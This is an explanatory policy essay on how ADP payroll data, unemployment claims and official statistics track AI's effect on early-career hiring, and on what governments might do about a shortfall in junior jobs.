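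Weights can't correct for the faster growth of ADP's clients, so the company also adjusts their growth rates to match the QCEW. Since January 2026 it has done this every quarter instead of once a year (Richardson and Decker, 2026, *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report*).

Any problem with the public count therefore affects the private estimate too. The QCEW data for March 2025 had unusually many missing values for employers of particular sizes, so ADP had to use broader cells and recalculate its whole history that way. The government also used its own QCEW records to correct the BLS survey, which had overstated employment by 862,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, according to KPMG's *Payrolls revised down in 2025, rebounded in January* (2026).

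The QCEW could not serve as a benchmark for the Canaries panel in the same way. Stanford's researchers could use it to reweight the panel's firms by industry, state and size. But the 19% shortfall depends on whether the early-career programmers on ADP's payrolls resemble those elsewhere, which the QCEW can't show because it doesn't record ages or occupations.

### How the Fed lost its feed

The Fed had received weekly ADP data for free since at least 2018, and Powell publicly described the arrangement in a 2019 speech. In a speech in Miami on 28 August 2025, Waller argued for lower interest rates. In a footnote, he cited the weekly measure that Fed staff built with ADP and wrote that it showed the job market still deteriorating after July.

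ADP stopped supplying the data after the speech, according to a person familiar with the situation quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). David Dayen first reported the cutoff in The American Prospect on 21 October, three weeks into the shutdown. In a letter dated 27 October and released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked ADP's chief executive to explain the decision and publish the weekly data.

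The next morning ADP announced a free weekly estimate of private employment. The committee's press release, *ADP Announces It Will Release Weekly Employment Data Following Warren Push* (2025), linked the decision to Warren's letter. ADP's announcement (2025) mentioned neither Warren nor the Fed. The timing doesn't show that the letter caused the release. ADP had been calculating weekly figures for years, so it could have acted overnight or planned the launch well before the letter arrived.

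It is also uncertain why ADP cut off the Fed. Dayen's unnamed sources told him that ADP was unhappy about Waller's disclosure, and that Powell had written to ask for the data back. In *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* (Roytburg, 2025), Erica Groshen, a former head of the BLS, guessed that ADP might have found a flaw in its data, faced investors who wondered why it was giving the data away, or wanted to avoid seeming to influence interest rates. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* suggested that ADP may have been worried about its clients. ADP did not respond to questions from either outlet.

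The public series is a poor replacement for what the Fed lost. It gives one national number, averaged over four weeks and published two weeks late. The Fed's economists had anonymized records for individual payroll accounts, including industry and location, about a week late. One advantage of the public series is that everyone sees it at the same time. ADP was still publishing it in September 2026, when it estimated that private employers were adding 20,000 jobs a week (ADP, 2026).

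There is no clear public sign that ADP has restored the Fed's access. Daly said in March 2026 that the Fed was using ADP data "even now", but she could have meant the figures anyone can download.

### What this means for the Canaries Dashboard

Stanford's researchers face the same risk. A monthly public release makes it harder for ADP to withdraw quietly, because people would notice a missing month, but ADP could still withdraw if it decided that the attention was bad for business. Groshen proposed a clear framework or a long-term agreement for the Fed, and either would suit the dashboard too. Such an agreement could require ADP to give notice before ending access, and could preserve the records already used so that researchers can still check past results.

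Results based on ADP's payroll records are hard to check because rebuilding the panel requires the company's permission. Without it, an outside economist can't test a different way of filling in missing job titles, for example, although the results are sensitive to that step. Fed staff and several academic economists have worked with the records, but ADP decides who gets access. Private data can also be expensive. Marketplace's *Why private sector data can't replace US government data* (2025) reported that one university pays up to six figures for some databases.

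Even researchers with access to ADP's payroll records can't see which firms have adopted AI, because ADP removes its clients' names, and more months of data won't change that.

ADP supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and has the right to review the research to protect confidential information. They also jointly produce the National Employment Report. A confidentiality review is much narrower than a veto over findings, and there is no evidence that ADP has influenced the results. But ADP sells personnel software that it promotes for its "AI-driven insights", so it has a commercial interest in how employers view AI. Testing for the same pattern in another payroll company's records would help, because the test would not depend on ADP's clients or cooperation.

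### Better public data

In July 2026 the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force to find faster and more accurate economic data. According to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026), its leaders are the economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former head of Walmart, Doug McMillon. Chetty is a natural choice because he directs Opportunity Insights, a research group that supplied some of the private data the Fed used in 2020.

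Other proposals would repair the official surveys. Groshen wants Congress to fund the BLS for several years at a time so that it can keep working through a shutdown. Waller suggested spending more on recruiting employers for the jobs survey, since the main decline is in how many agree to join. These changes would improve the national total but would not add age and occupation to the employer survey.

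The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs. The hub could combine evidence from different agencies, but the same gaps would remain unless the government also collected new information.

The most useful addition would be an occupation code on unemployment insurance records. Employers report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter, but most states don't ask what job the worker does, though some, including Alaska, do. The Census Bureau already uses these records to produce its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. With occupations added, it could count early-career programmers or customer service representatives at nearly every employer in the country, including the small and new firms that the Canaries panel misses.

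Employers would have to classify every job, and the missing job titles in ADP's records suggest that this would take work. The results would also arrive months after the payroll data. Once the full count is in, they could still be used to correct the Canaries Dashboard's fast private estimates, as the QCEW is used to correct the National Employment Report.

The Census Bureau could do more than ADP to test whether AI is causing changes in employment. It surveys businesses about their use of AI, and its researchers could link each firm's answers to the wage records. They could then compare early-career hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at similar firms that don't, without revealing any firm's name.

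## What should governments do with a warning of this kind?

The most important finding for policy in ADP's records is that AI-exposed jobs have fewer young workers because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. But American programs for people hurt by economic change mostly begin with a layoff. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no employer to give notice of a layoff and has usually earned too little to qualify for benefits.

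### Programs that begin with a layoff

Unemployment insurance pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. In California it replaces up to half of past weekly earnings, with a maximum of $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. New graduates often can't claim at all, according to *Why Today's Graduates Need a Jobseekers' Allowance* by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. Fortune reported that nearly 75% of unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits in 2022. A steady number of claims is therefore weak evidence that young people are finding work.

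Layoff notices miss them too. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects 50 or more people at one site. New York's version applies to employers with 50 workers and to layoffs of 25 people or a third of a site's workforce, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Since March 2025 the state's form has also included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. The National Law Review found that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none blamed AI or automation.

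That zero is hard to interpret. AI may have caused few large layoffs in New York, or employers may not want to admit it on an official form. Even honest answers would miss a company that cancelled its graduate intake but laid off nobody.

A federal bill would also cover unfilled jobs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report every quarter to the Labor Department, which would decide which other companies to include. Employers covered by the bill would count the layoffs, hiring and retraining that were "substantially due" to AI, as well as positions that were occupied in the previous quarter and that they had decided not to fill because of AI.

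That last count would include only some of the missing hires. Suppose a junior analyst is promoted in May and the firm decides in August to give the analyst's old work to AI. The firm would report one unfilled position. If it made the same decision in November, it would report nothing, because nobody had held the job in the previous quarter. Firms also would not report the jobs they would have created as they grew, which make up ten of every 21 jobs in the kept-pace shortfall.

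The bill also requires employers to report their industry code but not their workers' ages or occupations, although the Labor Department could ask for more. A more useful question would be how many people under 26 a firm had hired, and for which jobs. Employers could answer that without judging what AI had caused.

In August 2026, New York legislators and other supporters were urging the governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

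### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims can still show whether layoffs are rising among people who already had jobs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) gave each claim an AI exposure score based on the person's last occupation. They found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. Those occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017–2019 to 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the increase was not statistically significant.

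Claims did rise among college graduates. People with bachelor's degrees who had worked in highly exposed occupations filed about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022 and more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 the number had fallen to about 16,000, still almost a quarter above the November 2022 level. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half.

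The 2023 peak probably reflects technology companies reversing their pandemic hiring. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of people filing claims had started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for claims that were still high in 2026. But Hyman and colleagues describe the whole pattern without claiming what caused it, because they don't know which firms had adopted AI.

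Researchers checked whether claims data would detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" cuts. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

The rise among graduates may be consistent with ADP's records, which showed fewer young workers leaving exposed jobs, because departures include people who quit. If quitting falls by more than layoffs rise, total departures fall even though more people are losing their jobs. The California results for graduates also include older workers, and the state has an unusually large technology industry. Layoffs may therefore be part of the problem for experienced graduates there, even if reduced hiring explains the national pattern among the young.

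Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in unemployment claims among younger workers from exposed occupations, which they don't find surprising because young people are less likely to claim. The public version, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), leaves people aged 16 to 25 off its age chart because their numbers are too small. In the October 2026 data, average monthly claims from highly exposed occupations fell 1.3% to about 49,800. This is mildly good news about layoffs but almost no evidence about first jobs.

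### The career ladder

Reduced junior hiring could eventually hurt employers too. Much junior work relies on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach and AI is good at reproducing. Senior work relies more on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from mentors. Juniors get that practice by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, they may never learn what seniors know.

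The routine work also pays for the training. Firms hesitate to teach general skills because a rival can poach the worker afterward, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which lets it recover its training costs before the associate can leave. If AI can review the contracts, clients have little reason to pay that rate.

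*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. An apprentice who can't afford to pay for training, and can't credibly promise to pay later, works for the firm in exchange. AI makes the apprentice's routine work less valuable, which discourages the firm from training anyone. But it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which encourages training. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight (2026) as a race between the two effects.

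AI's effect on training depends on how much a trained person produces with AI, compared with what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above about 2.72 (*e*), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if AI alone did work worth $50,000 a year, a trained person using it would have to produce work worth more than about $136,000 a year. Below the threshold, the firm has less knowledge left to sell to the apprentice, so training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships. Payroll records can't show which side of the threshold an occupation is on, because they record pay, not output.

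A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can poach experienced staff from its rivals later. If most firms do the same, there will be few experienced people to recruit. No firm can prevent this shortage alone. Each firm bears only a small part of the harm, which is the main argument for public support.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on Garicano and Rayo, and on related theory by the economist Enrique Ide, to suggest why AI might affect beginners first. Their data fit the first part of the argument, since early-career employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

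The predicted shortage of experienced staff is still theoretical. Someone who missed a first job at 22 in 2023 will be only 32 in 2033. If employers were already competing for scarce experienced workers, pay for those workers should be rising, but base pay has changed little. AI may also learn to do much of the senior work by 2033. If so, there would be no shortage, and a government that had paid for long apprenticeships would have trained people for jobs that no longer existed.

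### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If AI is taking over junior workers' tasks, governments could subsidize junior jobs or apprenticeships, or change what colleges teach. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential. Of these, the paid work best fits the problem in the payroll data. Many of the other bills in Congress would retrain people whose jobs disappear, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). But new graduates have just finished training, and most need a first job more than another course.

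A general hiring subsidy would be expensive for what it achieved. If a subsidy for all early-career jobs in exposed occupations closed the entire kept-pace shortfall, only 21 of every 110 subsidized jobs would be extra, so the government would pay about five subsidies for each extra job. The government could subsidize only juniors above a firm's previous number, but growing firms would still be paid for people they would have hired anyway. If AI kept getting cheaper, the subsidy would also have to keep rising to make a junior worth hiring for the same tasks. Paying for supervised training makes more sense, because that is the part of a junior job that benefits other employers.

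A weak hiring cycle would call for a different response. Rodgers and Kassens of the St. Louis Fed argue that a market with little hiring and little firing is especially hard on young people. Such a market can also look like an AI effect, because jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree and people enter them later.

Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people at every age. Everyone enters the exposed occupation at 22, after college, and the less exposed one at 18. Employers in both then hire 20% fewer beginners for three years. In the exposed occupation, three of the four age groups from 22 to 25 shrink to 80 people each, so early-career employment falls from 400 to 340, or 15%. In the less exposed occupation, early-career employment doesn't change, because everyone aged 22 to 25 started before the slowdown. The same cut in hiring therefore produces a gap of 15 percentage points between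 the occupations, even though AI played no part.

Differences in the age at which people start exposed and less exposed work probably don't explain the whole gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21, though that sample was smaller and more volatile, and in jobs that don't require a degree. Starting ages are more similar in both groups.

To the extent that weak hiring is the cause, lower interest rates or more government spending would help young people in every occupation. Both are poorly targeted for a shortfall this small, since total employment in ADP's panel has kept growing. If AI is the main cause, firms might also meet the extra demand by using more AI instead of hiring more juniors.

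### How the findings have entered public debate

California has made the most direct official use of the research. Its governor's office and employment department helped develop the claims tracker. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) announced the tracker on 25 June, two weeks after the Canaries Dashboard appeared. The accompanying report by Hyman and colleagues cites the Canaries paper as a reason to examine claims by education. But it also cites the paper as evidence that AI "has affected the headcounts" of some exposed occupations, a causal claim that Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't make.

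The press has overstated the evidence in a similar way. In May the HSJ Chronicle (2026), a regional newspaper, used the earlier 16% figure to argue that the first rung of the career ladder was weakening. It said the figure held even after controlling for other factors that might affect firms' decisions. The estimate controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for differences in education, and controlling for those weakens the result most.

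The debate in Congress has often been about mass unemployment. When the Clarity Act was introduced, Hawley said in a statement released by Senator Mark Warner (2025) that AI was already replacing American workers, and he cited projections of 10–20% unemployment within five years. The payroll data show no widespread job loss so far and can't test that forecast. A legislator could easily misread the 19% shortfall to mean that 19% of young workers had lost their jobs to AI. That legislator would expect mass layoffs and might spend the money on people who had lost jobs instead of those who never got one.

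### Acting early or waiting

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to act before a crisis. He calls unemployment insurance "brittle and out of date" in the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head whom Trump fired in August 2025, also favor early action and support Kelly's bill. McEntarfer welcomed its help for workers "just starting out". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the size of the disruption is no excuse for inaction.

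Others want better information first. Warner presents the Clarity Act as a way to get the facts needed to keep workers from being left behind. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that another bipartisan pair of senators is seeking more data on AI and work, and that experts expect changes in tasks more than mass unemployment. Morgan Stanley expects new jobs to replace the old ones, according to Fortune. If that is right, large programs designed now could train people for the wrong work.

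The case for waiting is strongest for policies that only make sense if AI is the cause, and much weaker for help that young people could use in any bad job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would strengthen support for people who lose a job for any reason. For people who have never had a job, NELP proposes a jobseekers' allowance of up to $250 a week for at most six months, a maximum of about $6,500 per person. The allowance would replace some income but not the missed experience, so it isn't a substitute for junior jobs.

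Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), released in October, includes a jobseeker allowance. The allowance in an earlier version explicitly covered people entering the labor force, according to a summary from Senator Bennet (2025). The new bill would also create "transition wages" to support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Officials would have to decide whose job loss AI had caused, which they can't tell from payroll records or unemployment claims. Graduates who had never been hired might not count as displaced.

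### Tying help to an indicator

Automatic triggers could reduce the delay between a warning and a response. The earlier bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would start extra weeks of unemployment benefits in a state when its unemployment rate averaged at least 5.5% over three months. Under Wyden's new bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

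A collapse in entry-level hiring could happen without setting off either trigger. Early-career workers in the more exposed occupations made up only about 4.2% of the workers in ADP's data. Even if every job in the shortfall, including those that never existed, meant one more unemployed person, the effect would be small:

0.042 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009

That would add less than one percentage point to unemployment. The true effect would be even smaller, because many of these young people have found other work or gone back to school.

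A trigger based on the kept-pace shortfall would respond sooner, but it would be a poor basis for paying benefits. The shortfall can rise because less exposed jobs are booming, and ADP could stop supplying the data. Governments could use the dashboard to decide when to prepare. If the shortfall kept growing while hiring recovered elsewhere, a weak hiring cycle would be a less likely explanation, and officials could start a small trial of subsidized apprenticeships. They could offer the subsidy to a random half of the firms that applied, then compare how many juniors each half hired before deciding whether to pay for a national program.
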